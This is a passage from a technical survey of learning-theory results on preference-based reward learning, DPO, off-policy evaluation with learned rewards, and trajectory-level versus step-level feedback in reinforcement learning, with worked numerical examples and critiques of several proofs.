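But the intervals can be too wide to be useful. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, two rewards can differ by at most 2. At 95% confidence and an effective dimension of 10, the theorem's formula gives a ν above 12, so the interval is informative only when σ is below about 0.16. Verma and colleagues set ν to 1 in their experiments.

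#### Regret and width

Regret here is the amount by which the two options shown fall short of the best one on average, summed over T rounds. Up to logarithms, the main term of the bound is

d̃ × √T / κ

where κ is the smallest slope of the choice curve and d̃ is the effective dimension. This measures how many independent directions the possible comparisons vary in, giving little weight to directions with little variation. The bound guarantees improvement only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T. If d̃ grows as T^0.4, the regret bound grows as T^0.9 and the average regret per round slowly falls. If d̃ grows as √T, the bound grows as fast as T and guarantees nothing.

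Verma and colleagues assume the slower growth. They also expect d̃ to be larger than its counterpart for observed rewards, because it covers all pairs of options rather than single options. A larger d̃ makes the preference bound weaker, but it doesn't necessarily make the problem harder.

The proof relies on the same wide-network linearisation as Xu and Gu's analysis of Q-learning. For the linearisation to be accurate enough, the network's width must grow roughly as T¹⁴, where T is the number of rounds. With 100 rounds, this factor is 10²⁸, not counting the theorem's other constants. The proof also requires training to reach a point where the gradient of the loss is zero.

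The networks in the experiments had two hidden layers of width 50. With five options per round and five features per option, the neural methods had lower regret than three linear methods on a squared and a cosine reward. The researchers recomputed the gradient features as the network trained, while the proof keeps them at their starting values. The experiments show that a small network can learn curved rewards that a linear model can't, but they give little evidence about the very wide networks in the theorem.

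### Preferences that fit no reward

Everything above assumes that some reward explains people's choices. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) ask how much accuracy is lost when no reward does. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It scores each response by taking the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model, and multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by τ. The difference between two responses' scores is the predicted log-odds that one is preferred to the other. DPO therefore makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption as a reward model, and the analysis applies to any method that fits score differences with the logistic loss.

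Let f(A, B) be the true log-odds that people prefer A to B. If f is a difference of scores, it must cancel around any triangle:

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0

Wills and colleagues call the left-hand side the curl. Their triangle-curl is the average of the squared curl over prompts and over three responses to each prompt, drawn independently from the same distribution. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model.

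Take the earlier cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Each log-odds is a = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so the curl around the triangle is 3a and its square is 9a². With three equally likely options, three independent draws are all different 2/9 of the time. If two draws coincide, the curl is zero. The triangle-curl is therefore

(2/9) × 9a² = 2a² = 1.44

Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The model then predicts that they prefer A to C 84% of the time. If they actually do so 70% of the time, they still rank the options consistently, but the curl is a and the triangle-curl is 0.16.

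Pooling comparisons from different people can also create a cycle, even when each person is consistent. If a third of people rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A.

#### What a larger network can fix

Wills and colleagues measure error by the excess logistic loss, which is how much worse a model predicts choices than someone who knows the true probabilities. For the best network of a given size, the excess loss is at most

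(a term that shrinks to zero as the network grows) + (triangle-curl)/24

A larger network can remove the approximation error, but the second term depends only on people's preferences. In the 70% cycle, this term is 0.060. By symmetry, the best model scores all three options equally and predicts 50% for every pair, so the exact excess loss is 0.055, close to the upper bound.

A lower bound shows that at least some of the remaining error is unavoidable. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. With predictions restricted to between 30% and 70%, a network of any size has an excess loss of at least about 0.022 on the cycle.

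Adding inputs to a network can sometimes help where adding units cannot. Luo and colleagues' 2026 ranking paper gives an example with three tennis players whose basic strengths are 1, 0 and −1, and an age effect that is 0 at 20, 3 at 25 and 0 at 30. The first player is favoured over the second when both are 25, and the second at 25 is favoured over the third at 20. But the third at 25 is favoured over the first at 30, with a total strength of 2 against 1. These results form a cycle if the model's only inputs are the players' names, but one score function can fit all three if the inputs also include their ages.

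#### Finite data

With n comparisons, the excess loss of the best-fitting network is, with high probability, at most the sum of four terms:

- the approximation error of the network class
- the triangle-curl divided by 24
- 8 times the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks in the class can match random labels
- a sampling term proportional to 1/√n

For the theorem, Wills and colleagues clip scores to between −B and B. With B = 1 and n = 100,000, the sampling term is 0.018 at 95% confidence, well below the 0.060 from the cycle. More comparisons reduce the last two terms but not the triangle-curl.

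The theorem gives no overall rate in n, because it leaves the choice of network size open. Unlike Luo and colleagues' theorem, it does allow for imperfect training. If the fitted network's loss on the data is 0.01 above the best possible, the bound rises by 0.01. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* also allows a small shortfall of this kind, but neither paper shows that training gets that close to the best possible loss.

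Wills and colleagues also turn the loss bound into a bound on preference accuracy. This accuracy measures how often DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. High accuracy does not guarantee better answers, because DPO can make both responses less likely while still raising the preferred one's relative probability. No one can yet use the triangle-curl to check a real dataset, since Wills and colleagues leave a method for estimating it to future work.

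### More than one decision

Luo et al., Verma et al. and Wills et al. all study problems that end after one choice, so their theorems do not involve state transitions or long-term value.

As a result, a reward network that is accurate for one-step choices can still lead to worse multi-step plans. If the robot from the previous section used a network that had perfectly learned rewards summing to zero in each room, it would have no regret in Luo and colleagues' one-step problem but would choose the worse two-step plan. Verma and colleagues' confidence intervals have the same limitation because they cover only differences between options in the same round.

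Luo and colleagues average the reward error over the states in the comparison data. Over many steps, however, a policy may reach states that are rare in that data, where the error could be larger than the average.

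## How can a policy be evaluated when its reward was never observed?

Robotics researchers often use actor-critic methods with preference data. In these methods, the critic evaluates a new policy in every round using data from earlier policies, so each evaluation is off-policy. Hospitals and schools may also need off-policy estimates, because trying a poor policy on patients or students could harm them.

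Li and colleagues conclude from their theorem that evaluating a policy from preferences can be as efficient as evaluating it from observed rewards. The conclusion holds only if the reward is much easier to learn than the environment's dynamics, and their proof also requires two conditions that the theorem does not state.

### From comparisons to a value

The method uses two datasets for each step h of the horizon. One contains K transitions (a state, an action and the next state) from an older policy. The other contains N choices among two state-action pairs and the zero-reward reference pair. The two state-action pairs might come from a pretrained model or from an algorithm that explores without rewards.

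The probability of choosing an option with reward r is proportional to exp(r), which extends the Bradley–Terry model to three options. If the two pairs have rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 and the reference has a reward of 0, people choose the pairs 46% and 31% of the time and the reference 23% of the time.

Starting at the last step and moving backwards, the algorithm does the following at each step:

1. It fits a reward network to the N choices by maximum likelihood.
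2. It subtracts the network's output for the reference pair from all its outputs. For example, outputs of 2.1, 1.7 and 1.4, where the last is the reference, become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The result is the learned reward r̂.
3. It trains a second network on the K transitions, as in fitted Q-evaluation, with r̂(s, a) in place of the recorded reward.

The subtraction leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but it sets the level of the reward. If the reference pair's true reward is not zero, every policy's estimated value is off by the same amount.

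### The error of the learned reward

Li and colleagues assume that the reward depends on m features of the state and action, and that both the features and the function combining them have smoothness β. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, so people choose even the worst of three options at least 15% of the time. The bound therefore avoids the exponential factor that appears when reward gaps are large.

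For any ε between 0 and 1, a reward network of suitable size satisfies

average squared reward error ≤ C × [ε² + ε^(−2m/β) × (logarithms)/N]

where C is a constant and the average is over the state-action pairs in the comparison data. The first term is the approximation error, and the second is the estimation error. The best balance gives a typical reward error of about

N^(−β/(2β+2m))

Regression on recorded rewards would have m in place of 2m. The difference comes from how Li and colleagues' proof treats approximation error. Suppose two options are equally good, but the best available network overrates one by 0.1. This raises the log-probability of one answer by 0.049 and lowers the other's by 0.051. The two answers are equally common, so the average loss is about 0.001, which is proportional to the square of the error. The proof instead uses the largest change for a single answer, which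 is proportional to the error itself.

An analysis based on the average loss could probably recover the faster rate, N^(−β/(2β+m)). Luo, Fang and colleagues obtained a rate of that form for their ranking model.

### Why the two coverage terms add

In Ji and colleagues' proof, eₕ, the average error of Q̂ at step h, came from the next step's Q̂ and the regression. The learned reward adds a third source:

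eₕ ≤ eₕ₊₁ + (regression error at step h) + (reward error at step h)

Each dataset controls one of the last two errors. The proof multiplies each error by its own mismatch factor, again √(1 + χ²), to convert it into an average over what the evaluated policy π visits. Suppose the regression error is 0.02 with a mismatch factor of 3, and the reward error is 0.01 with a factor of 4. Together they add at most 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10 per step, or 1.0 over ten steps.

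Summing over the horizon gives the main theorem. Leaving out logarithms, the expected value error is at most a constant times

H × κ₁ × [K^(−α/(2α+d)) + √(D/K)] + H × (κ₁ + κ₂) × N^(−β/(2β+2m))

H, K, N, β and m have the same meanings as above, d is the intrinsic dimension of the states and actions, and D is the number of raw inputs. The smoothness α now describes the expected next-step value as a function of the current state and action. κ₁ is the sum of the mismatch factors for the transitions over all H steps, and κ₂ is the same sum for the comparisons.

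With perfect coverage, κ₁ equals H, so the first term grows as H², as it does with observed rewards. The number of raw inputs, D, still matters when it is large compared with K. If the input is an image of 18,000 numbers and K is a million transitions, √(D/K) is 0.13, about as large as K^(−1/7).

#### A missing coverage condition

The sum κ₁ + κ₂ appears because the reward error enters the bound twice. κ₂ comes from the error's direct effect on the value, and κ₁ comes from the Q-network's regression. The regression target contains r̂, which is the output of a network and may not be smooth, so the Q-network may not be able to reproduce the target. The proof therefore replaces r̂ with the true reward, which is smooth, and adds the difference between them to the regression error.

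This difference is an average over the transition data, but the reward theorem bounds it only over the comparison data. Li and colleagues apply this bound to the transition data without converting it. Suppose half of a car's transitions are on icy roads, while π drives only on dry roads and people compare only dry-road situations. The comparisons then cover π perfectly, but they give no information about r̂ in the icy half of the transition data.

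If a state-action pair is up to nine times as common in the transitions as in the comparisons, the typical reward error may be three times as large on the transitions. That factor would multiply κ₁, so the theorem's simple sum is justified only if the comparisons also cover the transition data. Drawing the compared pairs from the recorded transitions would ensure this.

Another solution would be to train the second network to predict only the next step's value and then add r̂ to its output. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) estimates the reward and the next step's value separately, though with kernel methods instead of deep networks. Li and colleagues' smoothness assumption would then have to cover next-step values that include r̂.

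### How many comparisons are enough?

If preferences cost almost nothing, the reward error should be no larger than the error from learning the dynamics. Ignoring constants, logarithms and differences in coverage, this requires

N^(−β/(2β+2m)) = K^(−α/(2α+d))

Suppose α = 2, d = 10, and each step has a million transitions. The right-hand side is then about 0.14. For a reward with β = 4 and m = 3, matching that value takes only 1,000 comparisons per step. This supports Li and colleagues' statement that their results "almost align" with those for observed rewards when the reward is very smooth.

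If the reward is as rough and high-dimensional as the dynamics, with β = 2 and m = 10, it takes about 20 billion answers for each step of the horizon. At four seconds per answer, one person would need about 2,500 years of continuous work per step.

Neither figure is a practical estimate. With 1,000 comparisons, for example, the formula for the reward network's size gives about 19 weights before constants. But the contrast between the two figures shows that the claim depends on the reward being simple.

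#### Learning the features

Li and colleagues write the reward exponent with d in their main theorem but with m in their reward theorem and discussion. The reward theorem supports m, but its proof treats the features as no harder to learn than functions of m inputs, even though they are functions of the state and action, which have d coordinates.

Any smooth reward meets the stated assumption with m = 1, because the reward can serve as its own single feature. With β = 4 and d = 10, the theorem would then give an error of N^(−0.4). Even with recorded rewards, the best possible rate for such functions is about N^(−0.22), so the theorem needs a further condition on the features.

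The exponent would not have to contain d if the features were known or much smoother than the reward. With β = 4, m = 3 and d = 10, unknown features would need a smoothness of at least 13.3. Weighted sums of the coordinates satisfy this because they have derivatives of every order. If the features are no smoother than the reward, the exponent has to contain d, as in the main theorem.

The table gives the comparisons needed per step to match a million transitions. The last column uses the faster rate that an analysis of the average loss might achieve.

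| Reward | Exponent of the error bound | Comparisons per step | At the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoothness 4, three features that are known or very smooth | 2/7 | 1,000 | about 230 |
| smoothness 4, three features no smoother than the reward | 1/7 | 1 million | about 7,200 |
| smoothness 2, ten features | 1/12 | about 20 billion | 1 million |

The figure of 20 billion therefore comes partly from the proof. But even at the faster rate, a reward as complex as the dynamics requires one comparison per transition.

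### What else the theorem assumes

Like Ji and colleagues' theorem, the guarantee requires independent samples for each step, exactly fitted networks and a form of Bellman completeness. It also requires people to judge each state-action pair by its immediate reward, not by what is likely to happen later.

The policy must not depend on the data used to evaluate it. An actor-critic method breaks this condition if it uses the same data to improve the policy and to evaluate it.

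Later researchers have relaxed some of these conditions in related settings. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) analyses an actor-critic method that learns from comparisons of whole trajectories. This method differs from the version for numerical outcomes only in how it fits the reward.

*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) removes the Bellman completeness condition for observed rewards. In the discounted setting, an exact Bellman update reduces the average error over the states and actions that π visits. Ordinary regression averages errors over the data instead, so a regression that is accurate on the data can undo this reduction.

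Van der Laan and Kallus weight each record by how often π visits its state and action, divided by how often they occur in the data. With exact weights, each round shrinks the error, and the function class only has to contain a good approximation to the true Q-function instead of the result of every Bellman update. At γ = 0.99 with their default weighting, the final error is at most about 200 times that of the best approximation.

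In practice, the weights have to be estimated too. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that evaluation is still consistent if the data cover the policy and the chosen classes contain the true Q-function and the true weights. Their analysis requires a convex function class, meaning that the average of any two functions in the class is also in it. The class of ordinary networks of a fixed size is not convex, because the average of two such networks usually needs a larger one. A version for preferences would also have to account for the error in r̂.

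### When feedback comes only at the end

In many real settings, people give feedback on a whole episode instead of on each step. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where each episode ends with a number, such as a patient's rating, called the human return. This number fixes the level of the reward, so the method needs no reference option, but it doesn't show how much each step contributed.

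The simplest solution is to assign the whole return to the last step. Importance sampling must then weight the return by the probability ratio for the entire episode, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With a reward at every step, an early reward needs to be weighted only by the ratio up to that step. Gao and colleagues prove that weighting rewards this way reduces the variance of the estimate if rewards are nonnegative on average and certain correlations between weights and weighted rewards are positive.

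The method therefore reconstructs a reward for each step. A recurrent network, which processes the steps in sequence, learns rewards whose discounted sum matches the human return. Many reward sequences have the same sum, so a second training term favours similar rewards for similar states and actions. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers, determines which states and actions are similar. Any standard estimator, including fitted Q-evaluation, can then use the reconstructed rewards.

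#### Tests with patients and students

The first test in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* involved four people with Parkinson's disease who had deep brain stimulation implants. A policy adjusted the stimulation strength every two seconds for at least 300 steps. The human return combined the patient's satisfaction rating (50%), hand-grasp speed (25%) and tremor (25%). For each patient, the researchers estimated the returns of six policies and checked them against more than 100 minutes of clinical testing per policy. Averaged over the patients, reconstruction reduced the error and improved the ranking of policies for all four types of estimator.

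The second test used records from 1,288 students in a statistics course. For each of 12 problems, a tutoring program chose whether the student would work alone, get hints or see the solution. The human return was the student's normalised improvement from an exam before the problems to one after them. The test used data from the first four years to predict the results of four policies used in the fifth.

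| Estimator | Error with the return on the last step | Error with automatic rewards and the remainder on the last step | Error with reconstructed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Doubly robust | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| Visitation-ratio estimation (DICE) | 2.33 | 3.19 | 1.01 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The automatic rewards in the middle column came from grading each problem and correlated only weakly with exam improvement. Smaller errors in the value estimates did not reliably lead to better policy choices. Under fitted Q-evaluation, choosing the policy with the highest estimate gave a regret of 0.41 with reconstructed rewards and 0.36 with automatic ones, although this comparison covers only four policies.

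Gao and colleagues' method is useful evidence that evaluation can work with feedback from real people, but they do not bound the error of the reconstructed rewards, so it is not a counterpart to Li and colleagues' theorem.

### Estimating how often people prefer a policy

Some methods estimate a policy's chance of winning a comparison instead of its reward. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses data in which a reference policy generated two responses to each prompt and a person chose one. It estimates how often people would prefer a response from a new policy π to one from the reference policy. This probability exists even if no reward function fits people's choices.

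Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and people prefer A 70% of the time. The reference policy writes each half the time, while π writes A 80% of the time. Counting identical responses as ties that either side wins half the time, π's true chance of winning is 56%. Xu and colleagues compare three ways to estimate it:

- **The direct method** fits a model of people's preferences and computes the probability from it. A model that predicts 50% for every pair gives 50%, and more data doesn't help if the model cannot fit the preferences.
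- **Importance sampling** weights each winning response by its probability under π divided by its probability under the reference policy, then halves the average. The weights are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A wins 60% of the recorded comparisons, including those between two copies of A, so the estimate is (0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4)/2 = 0.56.
- **The doubly robust method** starts with the direct estimate and uses weighted prediction errors to correct it. In this example, the correction is 0.06, which raises the wrong estimate of 0.50 to 0.56.

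The doubly robust estimate converges to the true value if either the preference model or the model of the reference policy is correct. If the analyst wrongly believes that the reference policy writes A 80% of the time, both weights become 1, and importance sampling gives 50%. The doubly robust estimate is still 56% if the preference model is correct, because the prediction errors then average to zero.

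When both models are slightly wrong, the bias is proportional to the product of their errors. This helps with deep networks, whose errors can shrink slowly. If both errors shrink as n^(−1/7), where n is the number of comparisons, their product shrinks as n^(−2/7). Halving the bias then takes about 11 times as much data, instead of the 128 times needed if the bias were proportional to only one of the errors.

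Xu and colleagues tested the method on a language model that writes positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, and the true chance of winning was 0.681. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference model with one that had not been fine-tuned, or both. Across 500 simulations, the error was much smaller when at least one model was correct. When both were wrong, the error hardly fell after 800 comparisons.

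#### What a winning probability leaves out

A policy with a high winning probability can still have a low expected reward, as can a von Neumann winner. The winning probability also differs little between very good policies, because the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat at large reward gaps.

A policy's value also depends on how winning is defined. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a policy produces a ranked list of responses, and its value is the probability that a person also puts the first response on top. This measures how well the policy ranks its own responses, not how good they are. A policy that gives two responses equal probability scores 50% on that pair, whether both are excellent or both are terrible.

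#### Long responses and many steps

The doubly robust guarantee requires the probability ratios between the two policies to stay below a fixed constant, which can be very large for long responses. If π gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the reference policy does, the ratio for the whole response is almost 14,000.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, avoid calculating these probabilities for one type of policy. A best-of-N policy draws N responses from a reference model and returns the one with the highest score. If ties are impossible, the ratio for a response that outscores a share F of the reference model's responses is

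N × F^(N−1)

With N = 4, the ratio is 2.9 for a response at the 90th percentile and 0.5 at the median. The ratio cannot exceed N, and an analyst can estimate F by drawing more responses from the model. However, the main method requires a recorded numerical outcome for each prompt, which pairwise comparisons do not directly supply.

*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) estimates a policy's value on the reward scale from pairwise comparisons. It sets the reward of one option to zero, as Li and colleagues do. It then fits rewards for the other options and corrects for the first-order bias of the fitted rewards.

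A similar correction could help with multi-step evaluation, but the usual multi-step doubly robust method cannot provide it, because it corrects the Q-function by comparing its predictions with recorded rewards. If r̂ replaces those rewards, an error in r̂ affects both the Q-function and the values meant to correct it, so the error remains. Correcting r̂ would require using the prediction errors on the comparisons themselves and tracking their effect through all H steps.

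## What is lost when people compare whole trajectories?

Li and colleagues' guarantee requires people to judge single steps. Comparing two complete attempts, such as two videos of a robot clearing a table, is often more natural. But the person then gives only one answer for all the steps in both attempts, so the learner has to work out which actions made one attempt better.

Errors in a reward model can cancel when rewards are summed over a trajectory. Suppose a model overrates one step by 0.5 and underrates a later one by 0.5. Comparisons of trajectories that contain both steps can't reveal these errors, but recorded step rewards would. If a new policy takes the first step and skips the second, its estimated return is 0.5 too high.

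How much this matters depends on coverage. In the earlier example, where the data come from coin flips and the policy follows one fixed sequence, the coverage ratio is 2 for each step (the step ratio) but 2ᴴ for the whole trajectory (the trajectory ratio). Theorists have published conflicting proofs about whether a small step ratio is enough when people compare trajectories.

### Comparisons that carry no information

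Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse learning from a fixed set of trajectory comparisons. Their algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one, then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy. This means the data only have to cover one good policy, but in the worst case the bound grows with that policy's trajectory ratio.

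They also prove that a small step ratio can't replace a small trajectory ratio in general. In a simple version of their example, an agent presses a red or blue button at each step, and only the last two presses can earn a reward. Either red earns 1 on each of those presses or blue does, and the learner doesn't know which.

| Last two presses | Share of the data | Return if red earns 1 | Return if blue earns 1 |
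|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | none | 2 | 0 |
| red, blue | half | 1 | 1 |
| blue, red | half | 1 | 1 |
| blue, blue | none | 0 | 2 |

At each of these steps, each button appears in half of the data, so the step ratio is only 2. Every recorded trajectory has a return of 1 in both cases, so people would choose between any two of them at random, and even unlimited comparisons would not show which button is better. Whatever policy the learner picks, it falls short of the best return by at least 1 in one of the two cases. The trajectory ratio is infinite because the best policy's trajectory never appears in the data.

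A second lower bound in the same paper concerns rewards that depend on the whole trajectory. All sequences of actions earn the same reward except one, which earns slightly more or slightly less. Determining whether it earns more or less requires on the order of C/ε² comparisons, where C is the trajectory ratio and ε is the acceptable regret. If C is a million and ε is 0.1, that is roughly 100 million comparisons.

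### When covering each step is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, obtain bounds that depend only on the step ratio. They begin with data that contain a numerical score for each trajectory. Their method uses half of the data to fit step rewards whose sums match the scores, labels every step in the other half with those rewards, and runs a standard offline algorithm on the labeled half.

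The central lemma concerns the reward model's total error along a trajectory. Up to logarithms,

average squared total error under π ≤ order H³ × C × (average squared total error in the data)

where C is now the step ratio. For H = 20 and C = 2, the factor H³C is 16,000, against a trajectory ratio of over a million. At H = 10 it is 2,000 against 1,024, so the lemma only helps with longer episodes.

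The proof relies on the data coming from a Markov policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state and step. Suppose a robot can reach a doorway quickly or slowly, and a reward model overrates the quick route by 0.3. To get the totals right for that route, the model would have to underrate whatever comes after the doorway by 0.3. But a Markov policy behaves the same way after the doorway whichever route the robot took. The model's totals for the slow route would then be 0.3 too low, and the error would show up in the data.

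The only errors that can remain are those that raise the reward of every route into a state and lower the reward of every route out of it by the same amount. These errors behave like the potentials that Skalse and colleagues describe. They cancel along any trajectory through well-covered states, even if that combination of routes never occurs in the data.

The button data violate the Markov condition. The last press is always the opposite of the one before, and a policy with no memory can't produce this pattern when there is only one state. If the same agent pressed buttons at random, all four combinations would appear. People would prefer "red, red" to "blue, blue" 88% of the time if red earns 1 and 12% of the time if blue does, so the comparisons would soon show which button earns the reward.

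In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie also require only step coverage and make the same assumption about the data.

| | Zhan and colleagues, buttons | Zhan and colleagues, second lower bound | Jia and colleagues | Ren and Xie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | sum of step rewards | any function of the trajectory | sum of step rewards | sum of step rewards |
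| Source of the data | any distribution over trajectories | any distribution over trajectories | one Markov policy | one Markov policy |
| What the data cover | each step of the best policy | whole trajectories of the best policy | each step of every policy the learner might choose | each step of the best policy |
| Regret | can stay large with unlimited data | shrinks, but depends on the trajectory ratio | shrinks, and depends on the step ratio | shrinks, and depends on the step ratio |

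The results are compatible because step coverage is enough when the return is a sum and a single Markov policy collected the data, and each lower bound drops at least one of these conditions. The lemma also improves Zhan and colleagues' guarantee, which uses a finer measure of coverage than the trajectory ratio. Under the two conditions, that measure is at most about √(H³C).

The condition on the data is easy to break in practice. Suppose one operator always presses red then blue, and another blue then red. Each follows a Markov policy, but pooling their records produces the uninformative dataset above. Adding the operator's identity to the state would restore the Markov property, but neither operator's data would then cover "red, red". Any dataset that combines several versions of a policy could have this problem.

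The lemma helps little with language models. If the state is the text so far, each state can be reached in only one way, and the final state contains the whole response. Jia and colleagues note that the step ratio then essentially becomes the trajectory ratio. Their improved bound for direct preference optimization is more useful for problems such as robotics, where many trajectories pass through the same state. The bound also assumes deterministic transitions and a limit on trajectory ratios. With returns up to 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the probability of a trajectory may differ from its probability under the data policy by a factor of up to 22,000.

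#### Getting step rewards from final results

Developers can sometimes avoid the credit problem by restarting the environment from the middle of an episode. To estimate the Q-function of a fixed policy μ at that point, they run μ from there many times and average the final results. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the actions μ would take. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy works as a step reward, because when a new policy generates an episode, the advantages along it add up, on average, to the difference between the new policy's value and μ's.

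Adding up Q-values along a trajectory can give the wrong answer because it counts later rewards more than once. Suppose one plan earns 1 at the first step and nothing at the second, while another earns nothing at the first step and 0.8 at the second. The Q-values add up to 1 for the first plan and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for the second, so an agent that maximises their sum picks the worse plan.

People could also supply this kind of information directly, by comparing two actions on how well things would turn out if every later action were optimal. Zhan and colleagues show that step coverage is then enough, provided near-ties are rare enough. The exponential factor in the bound also depends on how much return a single bad action can lose, rather than on the return of a whole episode, which can be much larger. However, people would have to know what optimal play is to make these comparisons.

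### The price of one score per episode

Ren and Xie work out how many more trajectories a learner needs when it sees one score instead of H rewards. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, and the score lies between 0 and H and is correct on average. Their algorithm, outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic (OPAC), repeats two steps:

1. It chooses a critic and a reward function together. They must fit the scores and satisfy the Bellman recursion approximately, and among the pairs that do, the algorithm favours those that make the current policy look worst compared with the data policy.
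2. It multiplies the policy's probability of each action by an amount that grows exponentially with the critic's estimate, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

After K rounds, the output is a mixture: the agent picks one of the K policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. (A dataset collected with this mixture would generally break the theorem's own assumption of a single Markov policy.)

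With enough rounds and no approximation error, the regret for n trajectories is at most on the order of H²√(C/n), so about H⁴C/ε² trajectories are enough to reduce it to ε. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the factor H⁴/ε² in general. When the reward at each step is observed, the known lower bound is H³/ε². Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to compressing H rewards into one score.

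The lower bound uses a chain with one state per step and two actions, and a rough calculation shows where H⁴ comes from. To lose at most ε in total, the learner can lose only about ε/H per step. A score between 0 and H can have noise of order H, so after n trajectories the learner's estimate of one action's effect has an error of about H/√n. Setting this equal to ε/H gives n = H⁴/ε².

If the learner saw each step's reward in the same chain, with noise of order 1, about H²/ε² trajectories would be enough. The H³/ε² bound must therefore come from a different kind of environment. On the chain, replacing the per-step rewards with a single score multiplies the number of trajectories needed by a factor closer to H² than to H. Part of that increase comes from the noise in the score. If the score were the sum of H independently noisy rewards, its noise would be of order √H, and the chain would take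 about H³/ε² trajectories.

The theorem allows the critic to be only approximately right, as a neural network would be. But it assumes that the reward class contains the true reward exactly, and that the critic class nearly satisfies Bellman completeness for every candidate reward.

#### From scores to comparisons

For comparisons, OPAC fits the reward with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The leading term of the bound is still H²√(C/n), but it is multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model. Ren and Xie treat that model as fixed, although it has to cover returns from 0 to H, a range that grows with the horizon.

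The exponential growth in H matters more than the factor H⁴. Comparisons reveal little about large reward gaps, so any constant that converts likelihood into reward error for all possible gaps must grow at least as fast as e^H, and the number of comparisons in the bound grows with it. For H = 20, e^H is about 485 million. Jia and colleagues' error bound for comparisons contains the factor V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible return, so it has the same problem if V grows with H.

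The bounds are polynomial in the horizon only if longer episodes don't make people's choices more clear-cut. This could hold if people judge the average reward per step instead of the total. But a person who watches one robot succeed a hundred times and another fail a hundred times would probably find the choice more clear-cut than after seeing one success and one failure.

#### Replacing the confidence set with a game

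For each policy it considers, Zhan and colleagues' algorithm has to find the worst reward function among all those that fit the data well. No practical method does this exactly for neural networks. Kang and Oh's *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the search with a game between a policy and a reward model. The reward model is trained to lower the policy's predicted return relative to the data policy's, with a penalty for departing from the maximum-likelihood reward. The penalty is the average absolute change in the predicted reward difference between two recorded trajectories.

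Their final algorithm, APPO, replaces the reward in the game with a value function. Given a model of the transitions, each value function implies a reward at every step, so the algorithm can choose the value function directly. It alternates between training the value network and shifting the policy towards actions with higher values. In continuous control tasks, it performed about as well as the best existing methods.

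APPO makes the computation practical, but its guarantee still assumes a bounded trajectory ratio. Jia and colleagues' lemma suggests that step coverage might be enough if one Markov policy collected the data. APPO's guarantee also assumes that each round finds the exact minimum, as most deep-network theorems for observed rewards do.

### When every step has to succeed

One wrong step invalidates a mathematical proof, however good the other steps are. In such cases, the return is a product of step results instead of a sum. Ren and Xie prove that learning from final results can then take on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and a step ratio of at most 2.

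A lock with H two-way switches shows why. If the data come from random settings, only one attempt in 2ᴴ opens the lock, and all the others look equally bad. For H = 20, the lower bound implies that the learner needs at least 262,144 attempts to bring the expected regret below 1/8. If the lock showed after each switch whether it was correct, one attempt would reveal the whole combination. If it showed only the number of correct switches, the result would again be a sum, and the learner could work out the combination from a modest number of attempts.

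Ren and Xie measure this loss of information with a coefficient that compares differences in step rewards with the differences they cause in the final result. For the lock, it is at least 2^(H−1). They prove polynomial bounds for a family of objectives when both this coefficient and a similar one for the Bellman recursion are moderate. The first coefficient can be infinite even for an ordinary sum, because adding 0.1 at one step and subtracting it at another changes no total. OPAC's main theorem still covers ordinary sums, so a large coefficient doesn't prove that a problem is hard.

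### Exploring with one score per episode

The results so far assume a fixed dataset. An agent that gathers its own data has to find good trajectories before anyone can compare them. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measures how hard this is with coverability, the smallest step ratio that any single data distribution could achieve against all policies at once. Coverability depends on the environment and the set of policies, not on the data already collected.

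If every wrong turn in the maze that requires 15 correct turns in a row leads to the same dead end, each step has two possible states and two actions. Data spread evenly over the four state-action pairs would have a step ratio of at most 4 against any policy, so the coverability is at most 4. A coin-flipping agent would still reach the exit only about once in 33,000 attempts. If every sequence of turns led to a different place, the coverability would also be about 33,000.

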